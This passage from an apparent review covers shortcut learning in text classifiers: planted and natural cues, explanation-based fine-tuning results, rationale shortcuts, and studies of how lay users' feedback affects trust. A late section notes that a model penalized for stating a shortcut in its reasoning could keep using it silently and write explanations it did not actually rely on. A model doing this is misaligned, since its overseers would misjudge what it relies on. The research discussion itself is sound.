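The best retraining method for HANS gave a small second model only the test results and combined its predictions with the classifier's during training. This reduced the benefit of learning what the tests already predicted. The method also gave more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. Accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0% for BERT and from 74.5% to 78.6% for RoBERTa.

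BERT was still unreliable on pairs that aren't entailed, scoring 55% in the overlap category, 19% in the subsequence category and 35% in the constituent category. Balancing can only make better use of existing examples, and McCoy and colleagues found just 72 training pairs in MultiNLI that contradict the subsequence heuristic.

On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, a different method worked best, which kept the language model fixed and retrained only the last layer on equal-sized groups. Accuracy on the worst of the 16 groups, each a combination of one of eight identities and one of two labels, rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% with the same kind of retraining and hand-labelled groups, so automatic tests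 can apparently replace those labels here.

### When a correlation does not matter to the model

A model may give little weight to a cue that correlates strongly with a label if using the cue would barely reduce its error. For example, if other evidence already gives a contradiction a probability of 0.99, the remaining error is only 0.01, so training hardly raises the weight of a cue such as "no". A model with better pretraining may therefore give the cue less weight than a weaker model trained on the same data. A cue can also be too rare to matter much.

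The clearest evidence comes from the pattern with "is" and "no" in the table. The edits lowered BERT's probability of contradiction but had almost no effect on RoBERTa's (p = 0.91 in a representative run). The evidence is much weaker for the pattern with the highest odds ratio. Its average effect on BERT, 7.4 points, was nearly as large as that of negation words, but the test had only 27 edited pairs, compared with 421 for negation. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test of this size would detect an effect that large only about a third of the time, so BERT may well use all ten patterns.

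They also ran UNMASK on film reviews, where it found sentiment words such as "terrible" and "excellent". None of the 13 patterns they could test had a significant effect on BERT, and they take this as evidence that the edits correctly distinguish patterns that only correlate with the label from patterns the model uses. Another explanation is that BERT could rely on a word like "terrible" but give the same answer without it, because the edited reviews still contained plenty of other evidence for the same sentiment.

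### What remains for a person to judge

UNMASK can establish that a classifier uses a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether it should. On CivilComments, the pattern with the largest effect was derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Editing them out lowered BERT's toxicity probability by 67 points. These words are often a good reason to call a comment toxic, yet UNMASK classed them as a shortcut, along with religious and racial terms. GPT-4o was told to propose only patterns that the task doesn't require, and the statistics and edits couldn't correct its choice.

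A person may also have to choose between errors. With the second-model method on CivilComments, UNMASK's tests gave better results than simpler pattern-finding methods on harmless comments about all eight identities, but worse results on toxic comments about all eight. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether a website's operators worry more about silencing people or about missing abuse.

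The edits also need checking. A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the label. In one published example, a hypothesis says that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form because "no one" knows the style. The edited version says that they "cannot" take it because the style is "unknown". The negation test returns false for this version only because its word list includes "can't" and "not" but omits "cannot". The edit therefore measures the effect of removing some negation words rather than the effect of removing negation. Edits also often remove several patterns at once, so the measured drop can overstate the effect of each one.

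Some shortcuts can't be written as a line of code. Ravuru and Srivastava give topic, style and hidden semantic patterns as examples, although code can test for measurable parts of style. They ran such tests on data about which chatbot answers people prefer, and in one category, answers with more than 300 words or more than three bullet points were often the rejected ones. A condescending tone or a political slant would be much harder to define. The tests also detect only whether a cue is present. Counting shared words identifies pairs in which a model might take the shortcut, but it doesn't teach the model how to work out whether the actor paid the judge.

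## Training models to write an explanation with each answer

Self-rationalization trains a model to output a free-text explanation together with its label, and doesn't require anyone to identify a shortcut first. People write the training explanations, each saying why a label is right. One task asks whether it makes more sense to put on a snowsuit or a swimsuit in hot weather, and the explanation is that snowsuits are too thick. A model that has to write this should learn to use the clothes and the weather, and rely less on something like the length of the sentences. The explanations are just more text for the model to predict, whereas the highlighted rationales in ER-Test set targets for attribution scores.

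### Explanation first or label first

A language model can classify a text $x$ by writing the label $y$ as its next word. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes $-\log p(y \mid x)$. If the model also writes an explanation $e$ with the words $e_1, \dots, e_n$, the loss depends on the order:

$$L_{\text{explanation first}} = -\sum_t \log p(e_t \mid x, e_{<t}) - \log p(y \mid x, e)$$

$$L_{\text{label first}} = -\log p(y \mid x) - \sum_t \log p(e_t \mid x, y, e_{<t})$$

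Here $e_{<t}$ stands for the words of the explanation before $e_t$. When the explanation comes first, its quality can affect whether the model predicts the right label. When the label comes first, the explanation can't affect that prediction and can only help during training, by changing parameters that the model also uses to choose labels.

Writing an explanation before the label might weaken a shortcut. Suppose, as an invented example, that every offensive post in the training data is long and every harmless one is short. In ordinary fine-tuning, an undecided model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, and learning to use length quickly reduces its error. If the text before the label includes "this post implies that women are not competent", the model may give "offensive" a probability of 0.98, which leaves little error for length to reduce. Length can still influence whether the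 model writes that a post implies something offensive. But the model can't predict words such as "women" and "competent" from length, so it has to use the post's content.

### Planted cues

*Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (Ludan, Meng and colleagues, 2023) tested the explanation-first version on four tasks, each with two labels. Models had to judge whether a claim is true (CREAK), which of two sentences makes more sense (ComVE), whether a social media post is offensive (SBIC), and whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI).

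They planted a cue in each training set by choosing 500 examples with one label and the cue, and 500 with the other label and without the cue, so the cue predicted the label perfectly. They used four cues in turn: a text longer than the median, a first verb in the present tense, a plural first noun, and membership in one of two clusters. An algorithm had formed the clusters from numerical representations of the texts, so people would find this cue hard to notice. The 500 test examples came from the original data, without the planted correlation.

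The table gives percent accuracy for the largest version of GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters. "Drop" is the accuracy lost by training on data with a planted cue instead of ordinary data, averaged over the four cues.

| Task | Ordinary data: labels only | Ordinary data: with explanations | Planted cue: labels only | Planted cue: with explanations | Drop: labels only | Drop: with explanations |
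|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 | 20.3 | 4.9 |
| CREAK | 84.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 79.1 | 15.1 | 6.0 |
| SBIC | 79.0 | 75.0 | 68.4 | 70.8 | 10.6 | 4.2 |
| ComVE | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 | 5.1 | 3.9 |

(The SBIC figures are averages of the published results for the four cues, which differ slightly from the published averages.)

Ludan and colleagues also measured the correlation between the cue and the model's predictions. If half of the texts have the cue and half of the predictions are positive, the correlation equals the share of positive predictions among texts with the cue minus the share among texts without it. For length on CREAK, the correlation was 0.85 with labels only and 0.33 with explanations. With such an even split, a model would call about 92% of long claims and 8% of short ones true in the first case, and about 66% and 34% in the second. The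 explanations greatly reduced the model's reliance on length but didn't eliminate it.

The results varied a lot between cues. With the cluster cue on e-SNLI, explanations raised accuracy from 70.6% to 89.2%, the same as without a cue. With the length cue on SBIC, they raised it only from 50.4% to 53.4%, when guessing would give 50%. The label-only model's accuracy with the tense cue on e-SNLI is uncertain, because it is 76.0% in one table and 85.8% in another. The higher figure would reduce that model's average drop from 20.3 to 17.8 points, which is still much larger than 4.9.

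### When explanations cost accuracy

On ordinary data, writing explanations lowered GPT-3's accuracy on three of the four tasks, by up to 4 points. Smaller models lost much more accuracy. The next table shows percent accuracy averaged over the four tasks. Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci are versions of GPT-3.

| Model | Parameters | Ordinary data: labels only | Ordinary data: with explanations | Planted cue: labels only | Planted cue: with explanations |
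|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 220 million | 71.9 | 53.0 | 62.0 | 49.7 |
| Ada | 2.7 billion | 79.7 | 66.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 |
| Babbage | 6.7 billion | 83.2 | 76.8 | 58.7 | 63.8 |
| Curie | 13 billion | 86.4 | 81.3 | 64.6 | 73.1 |
| Davinci | 175 billion | 88.0 | 86.2 | 75.2 | 81.5 |

Ada gained less than 2 points from explanations when the data had a planted cue, and T5-base lost 12. Curie gained more than Davinci, partly because Davinci already relied less on the cues. Ludan and colleagues suggest that small models have difficulty producing good explanations. This seems a likely reason for their poor results, since the explanation comes before the label and a bad one can lead to the wrong label.

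The T5 results also show why the drop in accuracy is a poor measure of robustness on its own. A planted cue lowered T5-base's accuracy by 10 points after training with labels only and by 3 after training with explanations. But the model trained with explanations was less accurate both with and without the cue and had little accuracy to lose, so its smaller drop doesn't mean it was more robust.

In another experiment with the cluster cue on e-SNLI, explanations helped GPT-3 only when the correlation between cue and label was above about 0.8. The correlation would be 0.8 if, for example, 90% of the examples with one label had the cue and 10% of those with the other label did. Few natural shortcuts are that strong. Even the header word "Posting", which nearly always marked an atheism post in the newsgroup data of Ribeiro and colleagues, would have a correlation of only about 0.52 with the label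 if the two classes were the same size. The threshold comes from one cue on one task, so it may be lower elsewhere, but a developer can't assume that explanations will help with an ordinary shortcut.

### Explanations that belong to another text

Ludan and colleagues think the method works because explanations show which features people find relevant. To test whether an explanation has to be relevant to its text, they replaced each one with an explanation written for a different text with the same label. On CREAK and e-SNLI with three of the cues, the original explanations raised accuracy by an average of 10.25 points over training with labels only. The replacements still raised it by 2.85 points.

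Relevance therefore can't be the only reason the explanations help. A remark about the Liberty Bell is no guide to what matters in a claim about whales, but it may still reveal the label if people word their explanations of true and false claims differently. It also makes the label a small part of what the model has to learn to write. Either effect could make the model learn the cue more slowly. Ludan and colleagues suggest that the extra text distracts the model from the cue, but they did not test this.

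Most of the benefit did depend on explanations matching their examples, though. On e-SNLI, shuffled explanations raised accuracy by only 1.2 points, compared with 8.9 for the originals. On CREAK, the model's predictions depended more on the cues with shuffled explanations than with the originals. The average correlation was lower with shuffled explanations (0.12, compared with 0.25), but that average includes −0.43 for the cluster cue, which cancels out positive values for the other cues. Ignoring the signs, the average with shuffled explanations is 0.40.

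People may not have to write most of the explanations. Ludan and colleagues started with ten human-written ones and had GPT-3 write the rest, given the correct labels. Training on these raised accuracy by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human-written explanations. This makes the method much cheaper. It also means that much of the benefit doesn't depend on detailed human feedback, since GPT-3 could supply most of the useful content.

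### Shortcuts already in the data

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, studied natural shortcuts instead of planted ones. (Alexis Ross is not the Ross who proposed the penalty on gradients.) They trained six models on SNLI, with up to 100,000 examples, and on a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions. The models wrote the label before the explanation. Each training example also appeared once without its explanation, because models trained without these copies had done worse in early experiments.

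To find the shortcuts in SNLI, they looked for words and other features that occurred unusually often with one label, and found 3,496. For example, "sleeping" and "cat" were associated with contradiction, and "outside" with entailment. They collected 333 hard test pairs in which such features were associated only with wrong labels. The table shows how many percentage points explanations added to accuracy on the hard pairs. A dash means the change was within one standard error over five runs.

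| Model | Parameters | 1,000 examples | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 140 million | +1.4 | −4.5 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| T5-base | 220 million | – | −2.0 | −2.6 | −1.7 |
| GPT2-medium | 345 million | +3.6 | +1.3 | −1.4 | – |
| BART-large | 400 million | +2.0 | – | – | – |
| T5-large | 770 million | – | – | – | – |
| GPT2-large | 774 million | +3.6 | – | −2.0 | – |

Explanations helped four of the models when training data were scarce, but often did harm with more data. A change of one standard error can easily arise by chance, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any single entry. Results on other tests were more mixed. On HANS, explanations raised GPT2-large's accuracy by 2 to 3 points at every training size but lowered T5-base's accuracy at most sizes. On the common-sense questions, the changes in accuracy on hard examples were mostly too small to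 distinguish from chance.

The content of the explanations mattered too. On 1,000 common-sense questions, explanations of why the right answer is right raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points, but explanations of why the other answers are wrong lowered it by 4.1. The explanations of wrong answers were about twice as long, but cutting them to the maximum length of the others didn't help, so length probably doesn't explain the drop.

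Ross and colleagues also shuffled the explanations. With 1,000 SNLI examples, the original explanations raised BART-large's accuracy on the hard pairs by 2.0 points, while the shuffled ones lowered it by 2.5. If extra text kept models from learning shortcuts regardless of its content, the shuffled explanations should have helped here too.

### Why the two studies disagree

The experiments differed in several ways at once:

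| | Ludan and colleagues | Ross and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | One planted cue that always predicts the label | Natural ones, thousands of them in SNLI |
| Order | Explanation first | Label first |
| Model size | 110 million to 175 billion parameters | 140 to 774 million |
| Training examples | Mostly 1,000, some tests with 4,000 | 1,000 to 100,000 |

Model size explains part of the disagreement. Ludan and colleagues found their largest gains in models much bigger than any Ross and colleagues trained. In both studies, explanations often lowered the accuracy of small models. Within most model families, the larger versions benefited more.

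Shuffling probably had different effects because the two studies put the explanation and label in different orders. When the explanation comes first, even an irrelevant one can indicate the label, so the model relies less on the cue. An irrelevant explanation that follows the label is just a distraction during training. Neither study changed the order alone, so this is a guess.

More training data increased the benefit of explanations for planted shortcuts but reduced it for natural ones, possibly because of how the two types of shortcut differ. With the tense and length cues on ComVE and SBIC, GPT-3 was 1.0 point more accurate without explanations when it had 1,000 training examples, but 8.4 points more accurate with them when it had 4,000. A planted cue has no exceptions, so more data only teach the model to rely on it more, whereas a larger natural dataset contains more exceptions. On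 the hard pairs, BART-base improved from 56.9% to 80.7% with labels alone as its training set grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, which left far fewer errors for explanations to correct.

The results of Ross and colleagues are more relevant to a developer with a large set of ordinary labelled texts, although their models are small by current standards. Planted cues help measure how much a model relies on a known pattern, but a cue that predicts every label is close to the best case for the method.

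### Other datasets and prompts

Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) ran much broader tests in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*. They trained T5-Large and the open model OLMo-7B to write a label and then an explanation, and tested them on 19 datasets from other sources. The tasks were natural language inference, fact-checking and finding false statements in summaries. Training on 128 examples per class worked about as well as training on the full dataset. The choice of training dataset mattered more. With 128 examples per class, OLMo had an average macro F1 of 63.2 when trained on a fact-checking dataset, but 55.7 when trained on e-SNLI. All the models wrote explanations, so the comparison doesn't show whether the explanations made them more robust.

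Yang and colleagues also found that models with more accurate labels tended to write better explanations, according to an automatic score that agreed moderately with human ratings. This may not be evidence that good explanations come from good reasons, because each explanation is scored against the correct label. An explanation that supports a wrong label will usually score low, even if it accurately describes why the model chose that label.

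Developers can also put explanations in a prompt without training the model. He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, gave five language models eight worked examples per prompt, then tested them on HANS and other datasets designed to defeat shortcuts, along with two ordinary ones. The table gives average percent accuracy for different sources of explanations:

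| Model | None | People | ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT, shown a few human examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.3 | 53.5 | 46.4 | 57.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | 59.8 | 59.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 |
| Vicuna 30B | 61.4 | 59.8 | 58.8 | 65.4 |
| Llama2 70B | 60.3 | 57.7 | 48.1 | 63.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 69.7 |

Human-written explanations raised average accuracy for only two of the five models. He et al. found that the models often imitated these explanations by repeating the premise and hypothesis, which adds no reasoning. ChatGPT's explanations worked best when it was given a few human-written examples. Without them, it wrote longer explanations, which often lowered accuracy. Asking ChatGPT to be brief raised Mistral's average from 46.4% to 56.2%. Most raters preferred ChatGPT's explanations to the human ones, so how convincing an explanation seems is a poor guide to how much it helps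 a model.

When He and colleagues swapped the explanations between examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than with no explanations. This fits Ross and colleagues' shuffling result better than Ludan and colleagues'. Prompting involves no training that the extra text could slow down, so only the content of an explanation can help.

These experiments used models from 2023. Prompting doesn't always work with a model that has already learned a shortcut. Ludan and colleagues took GPT-3 models trained on e-SNLI with a planted cue and added to the prompt ten examples in which the cue didn't correlate with the label. With the length cue, accuracy rose from 69.8% to 78.4% when the examples had only labels, but only to 72.4% when they also had explanations. With the cluster cue, the explanations lowered it from 70.6% to 62.8%.

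### Shortcuts that a model creates by selecting words

Even when the model writes the explanation first, the label depends on $p(y \mid x, e)$, which still includes the full text $x$, so the model can write a sensible explanation and then use the cue anyway. An older design prevents this by hiding most of the text. A generator network selects a few words as the rationale, and a predictor network chooses the label from those words alone. The rationale is then faithful in one sense, because the predictor has nothing else to rely on.

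Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, found that this design can create a shortcut even in data that contain none. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative beer reviews, all with full stops. A full stop says nothing about the label. But if the generator happens to select a full stop from 90 positive reviews and 10 negative ones, then

$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{“.”}) = 0.5, \qquad P(\text{positive} \mid \text{“.”},\, g) = 0.9$$

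where $g$ indicates that the generator made the selection. The predictor learns that a full stop means "positive". This rewards the generator for selecting full stops from positive reviews even more often, because the two networks train together to maximize accuracy. In one of the published examples, the generator selected only a full stop from a review that praised the beer, and the predictor gave the correct label.

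To demonstrate the problem, Liu and colleagues trained a generator to select about 10% of each review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these snippets reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while a predictor trained on full reviews scored about 58% on the same snippets, which suggests that the snippets contained little real evidence. The 95% may largely reflect memorization, since a generator that ignores the labels has no obvious way to link its selections to them. The predictor trained on snippets also did much worse on new reviews.

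Their other test is more convincing. They trained an attacker to select words from a review that would make the predictor give the opposite label, and it usually succeeded. To fix this, they trained the predictor to give both labels equal probability when it saw the attacker's words. After that, the attacker succeeded only about half the time. The generator's selections also agreed better with the words people had marked. For reviews of a beer's appearance, the F1 score for this agreement rose from 48.8 to 57.8, although each result came from a single run.

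A person reading the original rationales would immediately spot a lone full stop. A common word such as "nice" could become the same kind of signal but look like a good reason.

### Written reasons and real ones

Free-text explanations are harder to check because the model can write a reason that it didn't use to choose its answer. Suppose a newsgroup classifier has learned to associate Keith's name with atheism. Given a Christian's reply to him, it could write "the author questions the existence of God" and answer "atheism". A careful reader would see that the explanation is wrong about the post, but would not learn that the name caused the mistake. If an atheist had written the post, the same explanation would be true, and the reader would see no sign of the shortcut. Ludan and colleagues state that they use explanations only as a training signal and don't claim that the explanations are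 faithful.

The same gap can appear when a small model learns from reasoning that a larger model has written. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out that the small model may learn to go straight from the question to the answer. It can then write correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, or the reverse. They trained small models to correct faulty reasoning as well as to answer questions, and gave each example $i$ a weight proportional to

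$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{L_r + L_a + |L_r - L_a|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $L_r$ and $L_a$ are the losses on the reasoning and the answer, and $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. The numerator is just twice the larger of the two losses, so an example counts for little if the model finds either part hard to predict. With LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 44.3% with standard training to 52.9%. With Mistral-7B, it rose from 53.6% to 61.2%, but an earlier method reached 61.6%. Higher accuracy is only indirect evidence that the answers now depend on the reasoning.

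If a developer finds a shortcut in a model's written reasoning and penalizes the model for writing it, the model could keep using the shortcut without mentioning it, because the penalty applies only to the text. A developer who counted only the shortcuts the model mentions would then overestimate the improvement.

Ferreira and colleagues found a similar problem with attention scores. Training improved the scores but barely changed what the classifier relied on. Changing the input, for instance by deleting Keith's name, is a safer test than reading the explanation.

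## What non-experts' feedback does to models and to the people who give it

Most of these repairs depend on someone noticing that an explanation looks wrong. In several experiments, including those on SHIFT and HILDIF, the people looking for a shortcut already knew what it was, but end users usually don't. End users may also give feedback too vague to use, and giving feedback can change what they think of the system.

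### Noticing a shortcut that nobody has mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people discover a shortcut they have no reason to suspect. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a shortcut (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the shortcut to images it had placed in other classes moved more than 85% of them into that class.

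Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they would be to recommend dog-breed classifiers. In the control condition, they saw only the predictions. In the other conditions, they also saw one type of explanation: a heat map of influential pixels, scores for how much the classifier depended on named concepts, or the most influential training images. A randomly chosen group knew in advance which shortcuts might be present. None of the explanations helped people who didn't know this detect a faulty classifier. Among those who knew, only the concept scores helped, and only when the shortcut was easy to see.

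Complete beginners would probably not have done better, partly because people who don't know about a hospital tag may look only at images without one. When Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations for such images, they couldn't reliably tell faulty classifiers from sound ones. Similarly, someone who checks explanations only for newsgroup posts that never mention Keith won't discover that the classifier relies on his name. Heat maps also raised false alarms by highlighting shortcuts that a classifier didn't use.

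Non-experts did much better with an interface that showed them errors instead of explanations. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) displayed images of one class in two columns, one for those the classifier got right and one for those it got wrong. Users wrote a short phrase describing what the misclassified images had in common, such as a water background in pictures of birds. A second model measured how well each image matched the phrase, and the interface showed how well the phrase separated the errors from the correct predictions. The system then reweighted the training images according to the phrase and retrained the classifier.

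Twenty-six non-experts used the interface for a few minutes each, and their phrases raised worst-group accuracy on two datasets by an average of 17.1%. An expert also used it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found 31 groups of images on which a classifier did badly. Retraining raised average accuracy on these groups from 21.1% to 28.7%.

In *Clarify*, users only had to compare two sets of images, which is easier than inferring a fault from a heat map. But the comparison works only if the validation data contain exceptions to the shortcut. If every atheism post mentioned Keith and no religion post did, the classifier would make no errors for users to describe.

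Both experiments used images. Shortcuts in text may be easier to notice, since anyone can read a highlighted name, while a bright patch on an X-ray needs interpretation. The Mechanical Turk workers removed enough misleading words to improve the atheism classifier, although nobody had told them which words were misleading. But the researchers had asked them directly which words the classifier shouldn't use, not whether they would recommend the classifier. For text, Adebayo and colleagues cite Bastings and colleagues (2021), who found that how well an attribution method exposes a shortcut depends on the task, the dataset and the shortcut.

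### What people choose to correct

People who notice something odd in an explanation tend to correct that and leave the rest alone. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) observed this in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, a study of 36 Mechanical Turk workers who helped train a logistic regression model. The model used census data, not text, to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve workers only supplied labels, 12 judged the model's predictions, and 12 also saw a bar chart of the five features that most influenced each prediction. Each worker answered 20 questions for a model that had barely been trained and 20 for one trained on 200 more labels.

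The workers who saw the charts wrote 258 comments on them, of which 142 were specific enough to count as feedback:

| What the comment asked for or discussed | Comments |
|---|---|
| More or less weight for a feature | 81 |
| Removing, adding or reversing a feature | 28 |
| A comparison between features | 12 |
| A combination of features, such as age and education | 10 |
| The model's overall logic | 6 |
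| Changes in the explanations over time | 5 |

The comments about weights covered a median of one feature each and were imprecise. One worker, for example, wanted marital status to count "somewhat less". People often reacted to features that surprised them, such as gender or being married. Workers who saw no charts mostly wrote about the person's occupation, so the explanations broadened the feedback.

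Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni go further than the evidence when they cite this study for the claim that lay people are bad at adjusting weights. The study's researchers didn't ask the workers for numbers or apply their comments to the model. Someone who writes "somewhat less" may well struggle to choose between 10% and 30%, but the experiment didn't test this.

The charts also affected the labels. Workers who had done poorly in a practice round agreed with wrong predictions more often when they saw a chart than when they saw the prediction alone. Those who had done well gave better labels with a chart. The result is tentative, because each group had only 12 people. If it holds, it is a serious problem for debugging, because people who know little about a subject would be the most likely to accept a bad reason.

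### Lay feedback on a text classifier

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence on text. It reports two studies with 180 Mechanical Turk workers each, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants imagined that they had to sort their boss's e-mail. They reviewed 20 messages, taken from the 20 Newsgroups dataset, that a naive Bayes classifier had labelled as hockey or baseball.

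The first study used a poor model, trained on 16 messages and 76.5% accurate, and the second used a good model, trained on 200 messages and 94.4% accurate. In each study, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six conditions. Half saw an explanation that highlighted the three words in the message that most influenced the model. Within each half, a third gave no feedback, a third corrected or confirmed the labels, and a third named the three most useful words in each message and the class they indicated.

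The researchers applied the feedback only after the study, so an improved model can't explain differences in what participants thought of it. The table gives percent accuracy on other messages from the same newsgroups:

| Model | Before feedback | After label feedback | After word feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 76.5 | 83.6 | 86.2 |
| Good | 94.4 | 95.1 | 95.8 |

Lay people's feedback clearly improved the poor model, but seeing an explanation made almost no difference to how useful that feedback was. The difference between participants who saw one and those who didn't was less than 0.2 points. Participants seem to have relied mostly on what they already knew about sport, since about 77% of the words they chose for the poor model were not among the three it would have highlighted.

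This is some evidence against the idea that explanations improve feedback, though the study did not test shortcuts. Participants could name good words but not reject bad ones, and the test messages came from the same source as the training messages, so an explanation showing that the classifier relied on a poster's name would have been of little use. In Kulesza and colleagues' study of EluciDebug, people could also remove words, but the test data again came from the same source as the training data.

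### Frustration and expectations

After reviewing the messages, participants rated statements on a seven-point scale. They also predicted how the model would label a message it had previously got wrong. These are the results for the poor model, with about 30 people in each condition:

| Explanation | Feedback | Would be frustrated using the model | Expected it to correct the known error |
|---|---|---|---|
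| No | None | 50% | 63% |
| No | Labels | 27% | 80% |
| No | Words | 23% | 90% |
| Yes | None | 73% | 43% |
| Yes | Labels | 62% | 86% |
| Yes | Words | 48% | 73% |

Smith-Renner and colleagues found that explanations increased frustration and reduced trust, while giving feedback had the opposite effects. They therefore advise against showing explanations to people who can't respond to them. That condition was the most frustrating, but the interaction between explanations and feedback was not significant. Letting people name words lowered the share who expected frustration by 25 percentage points with explanations and by 27 without. People seem to like giving feedback on a poor model whether or not they have seen its explanations.

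With the good model, frustration was lower overall, and neither factor affected it significantly. Participants who had to name words without seeing an explanation trusted the model less than those who neither named words nor saw an explanation. This supports the researchers' other advice, that a system should show an explanation before requesting detailed feedback.

People should trust a classifier less when they learn that it is wrong a quarter of the time or relies on bad words, so not every loss of trust is harmful. Ghai and colleagues found that explanations made this kind of judgement easier. Workers who saw the explanation charts gave the early model an average trust rating of 2.42 out of 5 and the later one 2.99. Workers who saw only predictions gave the early model 3.83 and the later one 2.71, although the early model was about 16 points less accurate.

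The expectations in the last column are harder to defend. More than half of the participants who gave no feedback thought the poor model would correct its known error anyway. Some wrote that such systems learn from their mistakes or improve with use, and one participant in the second study thought the machine "gains consciousness". Only 13% of those who gave no feedback on the poor model explained that it had nothing to learn from. A user who expects a model to correct itself may see no need to report a shortcut, or may report it once and assume the problem is gone.

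### When feedback lowered trust

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) reports a seemingly opposite result. In the experiment, 153 people reviewed 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. One group removed wrong boxes and added missing ones, and believed that the system learned from their corrections between rounds. The other group only said whether each result was correct, and believed that their answers went to the researchers.

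The system was simulated, so nothing people did affected its accuracy, which over three rounds rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%. People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate, even when it had improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that this is because correcting an error takes effort and makes the error easier to remember.

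The groups differed both in the work they did and in what they believed about it, so either could have lowered trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, separated the two. They reused the data from two constant-accuracy conditions of the first experiment and recruited new people for the other two conditions. Believing that the system learned had no significant effect. People who corrected boxes still thought the system had changed for the worse, but the effects on trust and estimated accuracy were no longer significant. The original finding is therefore less certain than it seemed, and the new paper's abstract overstates the result by reporting lower trust.

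The other two experiments in the 2026 paper used text. A naive Bayes classifier labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and highlighted its top five words. The researchers had sabotaged it by reversing the meaning of "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture". Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected labels and rated the words, and others did both and also edited the list of words. Among 144 Mechanical Turk workers and 94 students, the type of feedback had no significant effect on participants' trust in the classifier, their estimates of its accuracy or how relevant they found the highlighted words. The researchers measured only these opinions, so it is unclear whether people noticed the three reversed words.

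The experiments conflict less once one compares what participants did and what they had to rate:

| | Smith-Renner and colleagues | Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020 | Honeycutt and colleagues, 2026 (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Sort e-mails | Find faces | Sort textbook passages |
| Items reviewed | 20 | 90 | 45 |
| Explanations | For half the participants | None | For everyone |
| When people thought feedback took effect | After the review | Between rounds | Between rounds |
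| Effect of feedback on trust | Higher for the poor model | Lower | None found |
| Effect on perceived accuracy | Lower when people named words for the poor model | Lower | None found |

Smith-Renner and colleagues asked people whether they would trust the model with their boss's e-mail, after telling those who had given feedback that the model would now use it. Honeycutt and colleagues asked whether the system performed reliably, a question about the results people had just seen. Someone can reasonably think that a model made many mistakes but will do better with the corrections. In the e-mail study, people who named words for the poor model trusted it more than those who gave no feedback, but thought it less accurate. The two studies from 2020 therefore partly agree on perceived accuracy.

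The 2026 paper offers another explanation, based on how subjective the tasks are. Correcting the box around a face feels like cleaning up after a bad system, because the face is either in the box or not. Editing a list of the five most important words may feel more like teaching, since the choice is partly a matter of opinion. This is plausible, but the image and text experiments also differed in length and in whether people saw explanations, and none of them varied subjectivity alone.

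### What simulated users leave out

Many experiments on repair methods avoid these complications by simulating the user with a program. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, the simulated user for CAIPI treated 20% of the words as relevant, using a feature-selection method to choose them. If the method picks words by how well they predict the label, such a user could approve of "keith", which a real person would reject.

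Real users leave most of an explanation uncorrected, and some become more likely to agree with the model after seeing one. They also get labels wrong. Ghai and colleagues had workers label the cases where the model was least certain, a common way to reduce labelling effort. Workers correctly labelled 62% to 67% of the cases selected for an early model, but only 54% to 59% of those selected for a later one, because the remaining cases were hard for people too. The later model's accuracy hardly changed after 20 of these labels. A simulation with perfect labels would not show this decline in label quality.

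Simulated feedback is still a sensible first test, because a method that fails when every correction is right won't work with real users. But success with simulated feedback gives only a rough upper limit on how well the method would work with real users, and it can't show whether people would keep using the interface.

The trust experiments have the opposite gap, since real people gave feedback but the systems never used it. This lets researchers separate the effect of giving feedback from the effect of getting a better model. But participants never saw their corrections take effect, and seeing that might persuade users to make more.

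### Do the usual safeguards work?

**Majority votes.** Asking several people and following the majority cancels out individual mistakes, but it can also discard useful feedback if each person comments on only one or two faults. Suppose that each of ten people has a 40% chance of marking a misleading word and a 10% chance of marking a good word by mistake, and that they decide independently:

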